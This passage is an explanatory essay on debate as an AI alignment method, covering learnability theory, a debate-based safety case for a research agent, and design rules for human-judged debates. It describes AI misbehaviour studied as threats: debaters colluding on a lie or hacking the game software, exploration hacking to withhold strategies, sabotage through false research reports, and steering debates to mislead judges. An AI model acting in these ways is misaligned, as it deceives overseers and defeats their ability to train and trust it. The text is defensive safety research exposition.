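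The zero-sum reward is meant to make the copies compete. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody can define honesty in advance, and the two could agree on a consistent lie. Competition can also break down if a debater hacks the software running the game, since it might arrange for both sides to win forever. As a further safeguard, the researchers suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. A deliberate lie would then be obvious to the opponent, who might still be unable to refute it to the judge.

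The reward produces honesty only if training finds the honest strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, by Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, studies this as a learning problem. In each round, a Proposer answers a question and defends the answer, a Responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know the judge's rule at the start and never see the true answers.

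One of their examples has a single yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. If the Proposer uses the good argument, the judge always gives the correct answer. If it uses the bad one, the judge gives whatever answer the Responder names. The Proposer starts with a random answer and argument and switches to another combination only when it loses.

A perfect Proposer would win every round, so a Responder that aims only to minimise its worst-case losses has no reason to prefer any strategy over always agreeing with the Proposer. If the Responder always agrees, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, wins every round and stays wrong forever. A Responder that instead minimises its regret, meaning the losses it could have avoided, can always name the opposite answer. The Proposer then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before it finds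 the right combination.

Minimising regret doesn't work in every case. In another example, debaters who each minimise their own worst-case regret can be wrong in half of the rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest training cooperating models. But the cooperating debaters in their theory share the goal of getting the answer right, and debate was supposed to produce that goal in models that may lack it.

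Lechner and colleagues also show that wrong verdicts can cause disproportionately many mistakes in training. Let *d* be the number of mistakes that the best learner makes with a perfect judge. They construct problems in which *k* wrong verdicts cause every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels cause about *k* mistakes, plus a term that matters less as *k* grows. With *d* = 10 and 1,000 wrong verdicts, debaters might make some multiple of 10,000 mistakes, while an ordinary learner would make not much more than 1,000. These are worst cases built for a proof, so real training may suffer less. But a judge who is right 95% of the time may still not produce a model that is right 95% of the time, which is a reason to measure the judge's errors before training.

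### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving worked out what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for trusting a system in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer has to defend four claims:

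1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. Near an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that share small.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Theorems about debate are mainly relevant to the second claim. Even for that claim, the developer has to assume that human judges reliably reward correct answers and that the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments.

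For the first claim, the developer has to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a particular counterargument, so that people don't learn about it. One possible test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward falls sharply, the earlier training had not reached an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas of this kind but no method yet that gives a guarantee.

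The fourth claim restricts how the company may use the agent. One copy advises the researchers and cannot run code. Another copy runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, this copy sends back a report and the company resets the data centre. The researchers may not ask either copy questions that involve value judgements.

These restrictions matter because an error rate doesn't show which errors will happen. If the agent answers 10,000 questions and gets 1% wrong, that's 100 wrong answers. They might only waste some time if they're spread over unrelated experiments. But one wrong answer that led the company to remove a safeguard could do more harm than the other 99 together.

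In 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case along these lines. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment researchers tend to write one to justify deploying a system they have already developed. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which specifies how the developer trains the system and requires training to continue during use. But the sketch covers the model's incentives much more fully than the other hazards of running such an agent.

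### Design rules that carry over

Exact disputes still suggest some rules for debates in which a person decides.

Debaters should commit to their claims before they know which one the opponent will challenge. The accuser also has to commit, as Alice did by naming the first mistake in the long proof.

The debate should also narrow to one point that the judge can check. Zhang and colleagues calculate when smaller checks are worthwhile for a person verifying by hand that one matrix is the product of two others. Multiplying the two matrices would expose any error, but they assume that a person would do this correctly only 93.8% of the time, so a false product could pass with a probability of up to 6.2%, above their limit of 5%. Freivalds' check instead multiplies each side by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. It is much easier and exposes a false product at least half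 the time. With the same total effort as the full multiplication, five such checks reduce the chance of passing a false product to at most 3.3%, and a true one still passes at least 91.1% of the time. The comparison depends on how hard each check is for a person. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assume, it would also meet their limits on both kinds of error.

The accuser should have to name the fault, and one proven fault should be enough to decide the debate. Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find this unnatural. If Alice shows that one of Bob's weaker arguments was misleading, the judge may still want to side with Bob because he also made a moving one. Judges therefore need explicit instructions to apply the rule. Some arguments combine many pieces of weak evidence, and a debater shouldn't lose just because one piece is weak. Debaters can state their confidence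 in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was overstated. If nobody can locate the fault, requiring the accuser to name it would make an honest accuser lose, and a protocol that checks at random is safer.

Finally, the last question in a debate should be easy enough that judges rarely get it wrong, even when a debater has chosen it to mislead them. Testing judges on random questions can't establish this, so developers could train a debater to defend false answers to questions whose true answers they know, and collect the last questions on which it wins. They could then give those kinds of questions to software where possible, and otherwise tell judges not to rule on them, so that a debater would gain nothing by steering the debate towards them.
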